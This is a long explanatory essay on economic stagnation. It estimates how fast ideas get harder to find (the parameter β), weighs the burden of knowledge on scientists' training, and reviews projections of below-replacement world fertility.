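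In medicine, the number of new drugs approved in the United States for each unit of research fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2015, even after a partial recovery from a low in 2007. Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life gained from falling cancer deaths with the number of clinical trials. Each published trial was associated with more than eight extra years of life per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, and with little more than one by 2006. Cancer research had become more productive in the decade before the mid-1980s, so a field can apparently get easier for a while before it gets harder.

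| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2010s | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
| US farming, counting US research | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| US farming, counting world research | 1980–2010 | 5.5% | 3.3 |
| Corn yields, plant research only | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 |

The values of β differ so much because β measures how much research productivity falls for each percent of progress, not for each year. The productivity of chip research fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than that of research in general, but chips also improved by 35 percent a year, so β is about 0.2 (6.8 divided by 35). Each doubling of chip density therefore took only about 15 percent more researchers than the last. Corn yields grew by less than 2 percent a year, so a similar yearly fall in research productivity gives a very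 high β. Neither value belongs in Jones's equation, where A is the technology of a whole economy.

### How a β of about 3 follows

Across the US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2010s, while the growth rate of total factor productivity fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country would have to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

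Technology itself rose about 3.3-fold over the same period. Without duplicated work (λ = 1), research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so β is the power that turns a 3.3-fold rise into a 41-fold fall:

β = ln 41 / ln 3.3 ≈ 3.1

Duplicated work may explain part of the fall in research productivity. At λ = 0.75, the 23-fold rise in researchers amounts to only a 10.5-fold rise in effective research, which gives a β of about 2.4. MacAskill and Moorhouse use that value, and Jones rounds it to 2. The data mostly determine the ratio of β to λ, so assuming more duplication means assuming that ideas get harder to find less quickly. With or without duplication, the unrounded estimates imply that each doubling of technology takes eight to ten times as much research effort as the last.

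MacAskill's β of 2 gives only a fourfold rise, because he combines it with a λ of 1. This is more optimistic than the US figures, which gives his argument some margin, because a shrinking population still stagnates when ideas get harder to find at this slower pace. A β of 2 also fits his estimate, in the notes to What We Owe The Future, that research productivity has fallen 500-fold since 1800. If frontier technology rose about 20-fold over that time, roughly the result of 150 years of 2 percent growth, then β is ln 500 / ln 20, or about 2.1.

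The 500-fold figure is much weaker evidence than the 41-fold one. Nobody kept statistics on research in 1800, and millwrights, instrument makers and farmers who wouldn't count as researchers under a modern definition did much of the inventing. If they were doing a lot of research, effort has grown less than MacAskill supposes. The estimate also assumes that technology was improving about as fast then as now, but economic historians generally put British productivity growth around 1800 well below 1 percent a year. If it was a quarter of the modern rate, research productivity has fallen 125-fold and β is about 1.6. Lifland's estimate of a 10- to 100-fold fall gives a β between 0.8 and 1.5, or less, because he thinks technology has risen more than the statistics suggest.

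### The slowdown since the 1970s

Productivity growth has also slowed, which worries even economists who have no particular view about β. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon estimates that US total factor productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, but only 0.6 percent a year from 1970 to 1994. Growth recovered to 1 percent in the decade after 1994, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, and then dropped to 0.4 percent. Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern chemistry transformed nearly every part of life, and that people could make such changes only once. He thinks computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work.

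Tyler Cowen, another economist, has described the slowdown as a phase that will pass. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* contrasts the two views and argues that people have read too much into the work of Bloom and colleagues. Their result is about how much effort growth requires, and growth can stay steady if that effort keeps rising. Ideas were presumably also getting harder to find before 1970, when growth was fast.

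How suddenly growth slowed affects how much of the slowdown β can explain. In the idea production function, growth fades gradually unless research effort suddenly changes, and US research spending didn't collapse around 1970. A fairly abrupt drop in growth suggests that something else also went wrong, such as worse regulation, weaker competition or more expensive energy. In the equation, such causes lower the constant α. A fall in α need not continue and people might reverse it, whereas β keeps making progress harder for as long as technology advances. The more of the 41-fold fall is due to a lower α, the smaller the true β is.

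### What the productivity statistics leave out

Many people share Lifland's doubt about the statistics. Statisticians value output mostly by what people pay for it, so they largely miss the benefit of free maps, encyclopedias and video calls.

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson tested whether gaps in measurement could explain the slowdown. He found that productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used the most digital technology. By 2015, the slowdown since 2004 was costing the United States at least 2.7 trillion dollars a year in output. Even the largest published estimate of the internet's uncounted benefits was less than a third of that.

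Even if technology is now improving twice as fast as the statistics show, and the 1930s statistics were right, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold, rather than 41-fold, and β would be about 2.5. The chip and crop figures don't have this problem, because they come from counts of transistors and bushels.

A measurement error of that size would change the income ceiling more through today's growth rate than through β. If population falls by 1 percent a year, lowering β from 3.1 to 2.5 raises final income from 1.58 to 1.65 times today's level. If technology is also growing by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent when population starts to fall, final income is about twice today's level.

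Total factor productivity reflects how well an economy is run as well as its technology. Italy's has barely grown since the mid-1990s, though Italians could use the same inventions as everyone else. This is a good reason to distrust figures for a single country or decade. It is a weaker objection to a comparison over eighty years at the technological frontier, but it still allows for a fall in α.

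### Whether the results are still to come

Research can take decades to raise productivity. American companies began selling electricity in the 1880s, but factories gained most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small electric motors. Paul David used this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. On this view, dividing today's growth by today's number of researchers understates how productive research is, because today's growth comes from earlier research done by fewer people.

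Research also took time to produce results in the 1930s. If effort grows at a steady rate, a constant delay lowers measured research productivity by a similar proportion in every period and doesn't change the trend. Only a lengthening delay could explain part of the measured decline. Suppose results arrived at once in the 1930s and now take 20 years. Today's growth then comes from the research effort of 20 years ago, which was about 2.4 times smaller than today's. Even so, research productivity has fallen 17-fold, and β is still about 2.4.

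Businesses also spend money on reorganizing and retraining that the accounts don't treat as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), estimated that counting the investments that go with computers and software would raise US total factor productivity for 2017 by about 16 percent. That correction to the recent figures is substantial, but small compared with a 41-fold change.

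### New fields and easy discoveries

Progress in any one technology usually slows as the technology matures. Engineers eventually moved from steam engines to electric motors, which still had plenty of easy improvements left. So although research productivity has fallen in chips and corn, it could be constant overall if new fields keep opening.

Bloom and colleagues looked beyond individual products because of this possibility. Their figures for the whole economy include every new field that opened after the 1930s, such as antibiotics, semiconductors, genetic engineering and software, yet research productivity still fell 41-fold. They also studied firms listed on US stock markets, which can move their researchers to new products when old ones stop improving. Research productivity in these firms fell by around 10 percent a year, though this varied considerably between measures.

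New fields could still make the future better than the past eighty years. The early rise in cancer research productivity shows that research in a whole area can become easier for about a decade. But new fields would have to arrive faster or be richer than those of the 20th century to bring β close to zero. Nobody has a good way to forecast whether they will, and a smaller research workforce would presumably open fewer new fields.

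### Ideas that don't become growth

A more serious challenge comes from economists who measure separately how well research produces ideas and how well ideas produce growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) linked patents to all US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents for each unit of research. Firms whose patenting grows faster also raise their labour productivity faster, and this link has stayed fairly steady. But the growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. The paper's 2025 version likewise found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents.

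Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly concludes that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity. The economy would get less out of the same inventions if, for example, efficient firms with better products grew more slowly than they once did and inefficient rivals survived longer.

This evidence is limited because a patent is a legal claim, and the amount of knowledge behind each one varies. US courts became friendlier to patent holders in the 1980s, and electronics and software firms began to patent small improvements in bulk, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Rising patents per researcher could reflect these changes. The steady link between patents and productivity eases this concern somewhat, but it comes from comparing firms, and a firm may grow partly at its competitors' expense.

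In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used Census data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that research had become more effective at raising a firm's productivity. They also concluded that new ideas now make competitors' technology obsolete more quickly. Each firm can then get more from its research without the country growing any faster, because one firm's advance wipes out part of another's.

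If these economists are right, much of the fall in research productivity is a fall in α, which would be good news. Suppose worse markets account for a fivefold fall, which leaves a β of about 1.8, and governments undo all of the damage just as the population begins to shrink by 1 percent a year. Technology would at first grow by 5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, and income would eventually level off at about 3.7 times today's level instead of 1.8 times. But a government would have to know which policies had caused the damage, and so far the firm-level studies have been better at showing where growth was lost than at explaining why.

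### Badly allocated research

The problem may lie in how research is done, rather than in ideas getting harder to find. In a 2018 survey, US scientists with federal grants said they spent about 44 percent of their research time on administration. Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag, in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (2023), found that inventors who joined large established firms earned more than those who joined young ones, but produced 6 to 11 percent less innovation.

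Both problems seem real and worth fixing, but they are too small to explain most of the decline. Even if scientists in the 1930s had done no administration, the time lost to it since then would account for only a 1.8-fold fall, compared with the total 41-fold fall. Poor choices of topic could matter more. A funding system that rewards safe projects might miss discoveries that would open new fields, and missed discoveries are hard to measure. Chips are a useful check because competing companies had every reason to spend their money well, and their research productivity still fell faster than the national average.

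Some of the decline may have causes within science that better funding would not fix. Researchers now train for longer before they reach the frontier of their field, which would be one reason ideas are getting harder to find, not an alternative explanation for the decline.

### The choice of benchmark

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth is the right standard. It may be unreasonable to expect the same number of people to keep adding 2 percent to an ever larger stock of technology. If each researcher adds a fixed amount instead, percentage growth falls as the stock grows, even though adding that amount is no harder than before.

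Technology has risen 3.3-fold since the 1930s, so in absolute terms each researcher's contribution has still fallen, but by about 12-fold instead of 41-fold. In Jones's equation, β is exactly 1 when each researcher's absolute contribution is constant. Even then, income reaches a ceiling at twice today's level if the population shrinks by 1 percent a year.

Most of the other objections point to a lower β, but the common simplification of counting only US research may have made the estimate too low, because US growth also depends on research elsewhere. For farming, Bloom and colleagues got a β of 2.2 when they counted only US research and 3.3 when they counted the world's, although the two estimates cover slightly different periods. World research has grown quickly in recent decades, especially in China, and counting it could raise the estimate for the whole economy too.

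### Whether science has become less disruptive

A separate dispute concerns the kind of discoveries that scientists make. Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using a measure called the CD index. It depends on what later papers cite. If they cite a paper but not the earlier work that it built on, the paper has apparently replaced that work, and it counts as disruptive. If they cite both, it counts as consolidating. The index is

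CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 to 1. A paper with F at 6, B at 2 and R at 2 scores 0.4.

Park and colleagues counted citations over the five years after publication. The average disruptiveness score for papers fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. The average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, so the averages fell partly because the number of less disruptive works grew.

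*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), a reply by Holst and colleagues, attributes the decline to the shrinking share of papers with no recorded references. Such a paper automatically gets the highest score as soon as anyone cites it, because the database lists no references for later papers to cite. Most of these papers did have references, but the database had missed them. When Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations at random but kept the faulty entries, they got a similar decline.

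Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant when they leave out papers without references, and that the database their critics preferred had more missing references than their own. Missing references clearly exaggerated the original drop of more than 90 percent, but a smaller decline could be real. Papers also have much longer reference lists now, so a later paper is more likely to cite both a discovery and its predecessors. That lowers even a correctly calculated score, whether or not science has changed.

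The outcome matters less for stagnation than the attention it received suggests, because the CD index does not measure how much a discovery raises productivity and can't be used to estimate β. Chips improved for decades largely through work that built on existing methods, which the index would tend to class as consolidating. However, if new fields come from disruptive discoveries, a real decline in such discoveries would give us less reason to hope that new fields will restore easy progress.

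### What range of β is plausible

The table shows how β and the income ceiling change if part of the 41-fold fall comes from something other than ideas getting harder to find, such as measurement errors, worse markets or wasted research. It assumes that λ is 1 and that technology is growing by 1 percent a year when the population starts to shrink.

| Fall due to other causes | β | Research effort per doubling of technology | Final income, 1% decline | Final income, 0.5% decline |
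|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 8.6 × | 1.6 × today | 1.9 × today |
| 2-fold | 2.5 | 5.7 × | 1.7 × today | 2.0 × today |
| 5-fold | 1.8 | 3.4 × | 1.8 × today | 2.4 × today |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 2.3 × | 1.9 × today | 2.8 × today |
| All of it | 0 | 1 × | 2.7 × today | 7.4 × today |

A β between about 1.5 and 3.5 seems reasonable, and 2 to 3 is the most likely part of that range. The lower end allows for a severalfold loss from failing markets and bad measurement together, and the upper end allows for the growth of research outside the United States. For β to be near zero, other causes would have to explain almost all of the decline, in chips and crops as well as in the national figures. The range is a judgement because no one has measured how much α has changed.

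Within this range of β, final income is about 1.5 to 1.8 times today's level if the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, and 1.8 to 2.5 times if it shrinks by half a percent. The uncertainty about β matters less for final income than the rate of population decline does, but it matters more for postponing stagnation. A tenfold rise in the share of people doing research would keep technology growing by 1 percent a year for about 90 years if β is 1.5, but for only about 50 years if β is 3.5.

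## Longer training before scientists innovate

Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because people have more to learn before they can look for them. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones of the Empty Planet model) calls this the burden of knowledge, and developed the argument in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008, published in a journal in 2009).

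An education can't be handed over like a factory, so every scientist needs years to reach the frontier of a field, and each discovery moves the frontier further away. Scientists can respond by training for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower subject and relying on colleagues for the rest. The invention of the microprocessor is an example of such reliance. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the design with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, so Federico Faggin did that.

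### How the model works

Benjamin Jones pictures the knowledge behind each field as a circle. A future inventor chooses a field and learns an arc of its circle, which takes more training if the arc is longer or the field's knowledge is deeper. People with broader knowledge have more ideas, because they have more knowledge to combine. Carrying out an idea takes knowledge of the whole circle, so someone who knows a quarter of it needs three colleagues.

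As technology advances, there is more to learn in each field, but people also become richer and spend more on education. If education can't keep up, each generation specializes more narrowly. Researchers then work in larger teams, and each person has fewer ideas.

The model also implies, less obviously, that training should take equally long in every field at any given time. People move into fields that are easier to learn until crowding lowers incomes there to the level elsewhere. A harder field then pays no better, so nobody will train longer for it, and newcomers instead learn a narrower part of it.

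With its terms rearranged to match the idea production function, the model gives

β = f + s × h

Here f is how much harder ideas get for researchers whose breadth of knowledge stays the same. The second term is the burden of knowledge, where h is the percentage by which expertise narrows when technology rises by 1 percent, and s is the percentage of output a researcher loses when expertise narrows by 1 percent. Long-run growth still requires a growing population, as in Charles Jones's model. A shrinking population would also weaken the incentive to train, because a smaller market for each invention makes a long education less worthwhile.

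### Evidence from patents

Benjamin Jones tested the model on US patents. The table shows how inventors changed over time and in how many of 36 technology categories he found the same trend.

| Measure | Sample | Change | Categories with the same trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | 2.1 million patents, 1975–1999 | From 1.73 to 2.33 | 36 |
| Age at first patent | US inventors aged 25–35 at their first patent, after 1985 | Up 0.66 years per decade | 29 |
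| Chance that a lone inventor changes field | Applications less than three years apart, 1975–1993 | Down about 6% per decade | 34 |

If the fall in field changes is a fair measure of how fast expertise narrows, the rate is about 0.6 percent a year. With technology growing by 1 percent a year and s at 1, the burden of knowledge would add about 0.6 to β, out of a total of around 3. The value of s is a guess, and this version of the model leaves out the research time lost to longer training.

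Differences between fields also fit the model. Teams averaged 2.91 people for drugs but 1.41 for amusement devices, while the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology. But the sample was limited to ages 25 to 35, so the averages had little room to differ. It also excluded many inventors, since 22 percent of first-time filers were over 50, according to Brandeis University's *The age of invention*. Benjamin Jones could find birth dates for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample.

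### Nobel laureates and great inventors

In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Benjamin Jones studied 547 Nobel Prize winners and 286 inventors listed in histories of technology. The average age at which they did their famous work rose by five or six years over the 20th century, or about eight years after he allowed for their fields and countries of birth. Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011) reports that before 1905, about a fifth of the winners in physics, chemistry and medicine had done their prize-winning work before they were 30, but by 2000 hardly any had.

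Part of the rise in age reflects an ageing population, which contains more 50-year-olds who might make a discovery. Using census data for the American winners and inventors, Benjamin Jones attributes about 40 percent of the rise to this and the rest to a later start in research. He estimates that great innovators became active in research at about age 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000, and did not become more productive later in life to make up for it. Other things equal, the later start lowers a person's lifetime output by 30 percent.

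He compares this 30 percent loss with a fall of about 70 percent in what the average research worker contributes to productivity growth, and concludes that late starts explain nearly half of the fall. That share is too high, because it takes more than three successive falls of 30 percent to produce a fall of 70 percent. Late starts explain even less of the 41-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s. Removing a 30 percent loss from that figure lowers β only from 3.1 to 2.8.

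A late start may also change what people invent. In *Invention and the Life Course*, Kaltenberg, Jaffe and Lachman (2021) found that as lone inventors age, their patents score higher on originality but lower on disruptiveness, and receive fewer citations.

### The opening of Soviet mathematics

Trends over time can't easily show that growing knowledge causes specialization, because email, travel and laboratory equipment changed over the same decades. The collapse of the Soviet Union provided a better test. Until about 1990, the Soviet government severely restricted its mathematicians' travel and publication abroad. Their results then reached the rest of the world quite suddenly, and in some subfields much more than in others.

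*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) compares the three subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, including partial differential equations, with the three where they had been weakest. It covers about 133,000 papers from 1970 to 2010, none with a Soviet author. The average number of authors rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the Soviet-strong subfields and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the others. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the extra growth at 8 percent after adjusting for year and subfield. The gap between the two groups had been stable for the two decades before 1990. Mathematicians in the Soviet-strong subfields also became more specialized, publishing in about 7 percent fewer areas relative to the others.

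Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, and Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Americans working on the same topics became less productive and more often stopped publishing. Such competition could also push people to collaborate, but teams in Japanese journals grew by a similar amount even though few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan. The published version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), adds that the effect was unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived in a country.

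This is the best evidence that more knowledge leads to narrower expertise and larger teams. The effect was moderate, accounting for roughly a quarter of the growth in team size in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians were strong. People might also absorb a gradual increase in knowledge more easily than a sudden one. The study did not measure how long mathematicians trained.

In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics* (2019), Brendel and Schweitzer followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. Authors' average age at their first paper in one of these journals rose, as did the number of coauthors and the number of references in single-author papers. In *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research* (2021), Brendel and Schweitzer found that economists' age at first publication also rose.

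### Five years out of a forty-year career

Suppose scientists now do research for 40 years, and training grows by five years without anyone retiring later. Each career would lose 12.5 percent of its research time. The loss in output would be larger than that if the missing years were unusually productive. Benjamin Jones estimated that losing eight years reduces lifetime output by 30 percent. At that rate, losing five years would reduce it by about 20 percent.

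The table adds this loss to a population decline of 1 percent a year, using Charles Jones's equation with β = 3, λ = 1 and technology initially growing by 1 percent a year. The whole loss is applied when the decline begins, though in practice it would build up over about 40 years as older scientists retired.

| Extra training | Research lost per career | Research still to come, in years of work at today's scale | Final income |
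|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 | 1.59 × today |
| Five years of average productivity | 12.5% | 87.5 | 1.54 × today |
| Five years, at Benjamin Jones's rate | 20% | 80 | 1.50 × today |

The 12.5 percent loss equals the effect of about 13 years of population decline. After a century, the shrinking population alone would leave 37 percent of today's research effort, and five more years of training would reduce that to 32 percent. If training instead kept lengthening by eight years a century, about 80 years' worth of research at today's rate would remain. The estimate of β already includes part of the loss, because research budgets often pay for people who are still in training.

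Specialization could become a bigger problem than lost time. If expertise narrows by 6 percent a decade while the number of scientists falls by 1 percent a year, the number of people in each speciality halves about every 43 years. Large fields could cope for a long time, but in small ones, teams might be unable to find the specialists they need, and one retirement could leave nobody to train a successor.

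### Other reasons for late starts

Universities and funders may delay careers for reasons that have little to do with how much there is to learn. Doctorates and temporary research posts in the life sciences have lengthened since the 1960s, perhaps partly because universities train more biologists than they have permanent jobs for. Scientists may also need a longer record of work to win large grants. Benjamin Jones replies that economists rarely need such grants, yet they too now do their prize-winning work later. The age at first patent has also risen among inventors in companies, universities and government. Jones's reply does less to rule out delays caused by credential rules, because economists need doctorates too.

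The world wars provide a partial test of whether training matters. Future Nobel laureates who were between degrees when either war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others, apparently because they had to make up the lost training. But universities could have caused the same delay just by requiring a doctorate. Laureates who were between degrees when the Second World War broke out also did their great work two to three years later, while the First World War had little effect on when laureates did theirs.

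Benjamin Jones's best argument rests on both how long scientists train and how much of their field they learn. If training took longer only because universities padded their courses, scientists should finish at least as broadly educated as before. If training instead takes 10 percent longer and covers 10 percent less of a field, reaching the frontier across the same share of the field takes 22 percent longer than before (1.1 divided by 0.9).

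Scientists could also become more specialized because research communities have grown, just as a city supports more specialized shops than a village. If so, a smaller population would force some of them to broaden again, which would require more training. Teams also don't always exist to combine different skills. *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024) attributes almost all the growth in US inventors' teamwork between 1920 and 1945 to firms and their laboratories, where teammates had more similar skills than those in other teams.

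Another objection is that progress can make a field easier to learn. The essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge* argues that new discoveries often replace old knowledge completely, so later scientists can skip it. This happened in physics in the early 20th century, when quantum mechanics replaced much of the older theory. The ages at which physicists earned their doctorates and did their prize-winning work fell until the late 1920s, then rose again. No other Nobel field shows such a dip.

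Good textbooks have a similar effect, since teenagers now learn calculus that 17th-century mathematicians struggled to invent. But the measured ages already reflect the theories people no longer need and the better textbooks, and they still rose over the century. Seven of the 36 patent categories show no rise in age at first patent, though many of those samples are small. So simplification can outpace new knowledge in one field for a few decades, but it has not in science as a whole.

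### Whether AI can shorten the path

AI could help people learn faster, but early trials show that the results depend heavily on the tool's design. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues reported that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class on the same material, usually in less time. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse on a later exam, taken without the chatbot, than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

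AI can also search the literature for people. Skarlinski and colleagues found in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) that their system answered questions about biology papers at least as well as trained biologists. Such a tool saves reading time and could supply facts from a neighbouring speciality, so a scientist might need fewer colleagues, but using it is not the same as learning the field well enough to notice a wrong answer. None of these three studies followed people long enough to show whether they would start research sooner, and an hour-long physics lesson is a poor guide to a decade of training. If AI also takes over the junior posts where scientists learn judgement, it could make training longer overall even while it speeds up the coursework.

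AI may also add to what people have to learn. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu asks what happens if machines can produce and check proofs faster than people can understand them. Mathematicians have tested AI models on ten technical results from their own research. By unofficial counts, the models proved between six and eight of them, but they also produced a great deal of useless output. Mathematicians would fall further behind the frontier if they had to understand every such proof, but they could skip many if they trusted the checking.

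Even a very successful AI tutor would have a limited effect on stagnation as long as people still did the research. If AI reversed the entire eight-year delay that built up over the 20th century, each scientist's lifetime output would rise by 43 percent, on Benjamin Jones's estimate. With the population falling by 1 percent a year, that increase would keep total research constant for about 36 years, but would keep technology growing by 1 percent a year for only about nine. Final income would be 1.74 times today's level instead of 1.59 times.

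## Whether fertility will stay below replacement

Progress reaches a ceiling in Charles Jones's model only if the population keeps shrinking, and that would require centuries of fertility below replacement. World fertility has fallen from about 4 children per woman to 2.2 in the past fifty years, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Beyond the Headlines*. Africa still averages 4.1, with national rates from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad. The average for Asia and the Pacific is 1.8, according to *UN agency* (2026), a Philippine news report on the UN Population Fund's latest figures. South Korea's rate reached a record low of 0.7 in 2023 (Deseret News, 2024).

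Even the present world fertility rate is uncertain. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists estimates of 2.2 births per woman from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the United Nations and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. Many poor countries don't register all births, so they depend on household surveys. The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) says aid cuts will probably make those surveys less frequent. The same cuts helped delay the UN's next set of projections from 2026 to 2027, so its 2024 revision is still the latest.

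### When the population will peak

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, projected an earlier and lower peak. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect an even earlier peak, according to *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 红星新闻. Only the UN's low scenario, which assumes half a child fewer per woman than its main projection, has an earlier peak than theirs (Wood Mackenzie, *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand*, 2026).

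| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| UN, main projection (2024) | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| IHME (2020) | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) | 9.0 billion | 2056 |
| UN, low scenario (2024) | 8.9 billion | 2053 |

The UN and IHME disagree mainly about what happens after fertility has fallen. The UN's model assumes that very low rates drift back up towards a long-run average, so it projects that China's will rise from about 1.0 now to about 1.35 in 2100. IHME's model ties the number of children to women's schooling and access to contraception. Both are still spreading, so IHME expects fertility to keep falling, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. Both organisations project global fertility below replacement in 2100, with the UN at about 1.8 children per woman and IHME at 1.59 in its 2024 forecast, down from 1.66 in its 2020 forecast.

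Fertility has recovered slightly in some countries, but most of these recoveries didn't last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looked at 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, largely because women had stopped delaying births to ever later ages. It has since dropped back below 1.5 in 32 of those 40. For the next 15 years, the paper forecasts more countries below 1.5 than the UN does, but fewer below 1.3 than IHME does.

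The UN has also lowered its projected peak in world population and moved it earlier. According to the data site Voronoi, the UN's 2019 projections had the population still growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 edition had a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition moved the peak to 2084.

Fernández-Villaverde disputes the UN's estimates of current fertility as well as its projections. He told Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2023. The UN doesn't expect this until 2036, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*. In a paper, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say more cautiously that fertility is likely below replacement as of 2026.

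Some recent counts support him. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, when the UN had expected 6.2, and Wood Mackenzie calculates that its population is already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection. For the Philippines, the UN Population Fund lists 1.9 children per woman, but a 2025 national survey found 1.7, down from 2.7 in 2017. But the world figure depends heavily on African countries where the data are poorest. The exact date of the crossing matters little for stagnation, because momentum would keep the population growing for decades afterwards.

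### How fast the population would shrink

At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is 71 percent as large as the one before (1.5 divided by 2.1). After two generations, 51 percent remains, so the population halves roughly every 60 years. After ten generations, or about 300 years, 9 billion people would shrink to about 300 million.

The table gives the halving time at other rates, assuming 30 years between generations. The last column comes from Geruso and Spears's *With a Whimper*, which follows the UN's projection to 2100 and then assumes every country moves to the given rate. They chose 10 million births a year as a rough marker for a population that might struggle to sustain a complex economy. The world last had that few births a year in about 800 BC, and now has around 140 million a year.

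| Children per woman | Next generation, as a share of the last | Years to halve | Births fall below 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 135 | 2660 |
| 1.66 | 79% | 88 | 2445 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 62 | 2345 |
| 1.2 | 57% | 37 | 2280 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 28 | 2270 |

A return to exactly 2.1 children per woman would stop the decline without reversing it. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-term population projections* that the size at which the population settles depends on when fertility recovers. If it recovered after 120 years at 1.5 children per woman, the population would settle at about a quarter of its starting size. In Jones's model, a stable population of that size is enough to remove the ceiling on progress, but growth would still be much slower than before.

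### Why fertility might not return to two

Geruso and Spears argue that nothing pulls fertility toward about two children per woman, although many people expect it to settle there because that would keep the population stable. Couples decide whether to have children for reasons that have nothing to do with keeping the average at replacement, and nobody chooses the average for a whole population. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for fifty years without any sign of such a pull.

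Their best historical evidence concerns completed fertility, the number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their fertile years. Among women born since 1950, completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with reliable records, and it has not risen above 2 again in any of them. Canada is now at 1.8, Scotland at 1.7, Taiwan at 1.5 and Japan at 1.4.

The 27 cases are weaker evidence than they look. Only women born before about 1980 have finished having children, so the record covers about thirty years of births, roughly a single generation. The countries also went through many of the same changes at once, such as better contraception and longer education for women, so they don't amount to 27 independent tests.

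Starting the count in 1950 also leaves out the baby boom. British women born around 1907 had about 1.8 children on average, while those born in the mid-1930s had about 2.4. So completed fertility has recovered from below two at least once, in a rich industrial country and without any policy designed to raise it. But the boom came before the contraceptive pill was widely available, and it lasted only about a generation. A world that depended on a recovery would need a much longer one.

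Geruso and Spears don't claim certainty. They cite a statistical projection by Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90 percent chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300, with a typical rate of about 1.7 children per woman. Such projections extend past patterns and can miss a change in culture that has no precedent in the data, so the chance that fertility returns to replacement by then may be higher than 10 percent.

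Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick reach a similar conclusion from annual rates. In the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they separate a worldwide trend in fertility since 1950 from the trends of 236 individual countries. The country trends now drive the decline, with 219 pointing downwards and none levelling off. Fertility has fallen most in countries with low or middle incomes, and among women with little money or schooling, which undermines the idea that poor countries will make up for births missing in rich ones. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* summarizes a talk in which Fernández-Villaverde gave fertility rates of 1.06 for Colombia, 1.44 for Iran and 1.48 for Turkey, all lower than the rate in the United States.

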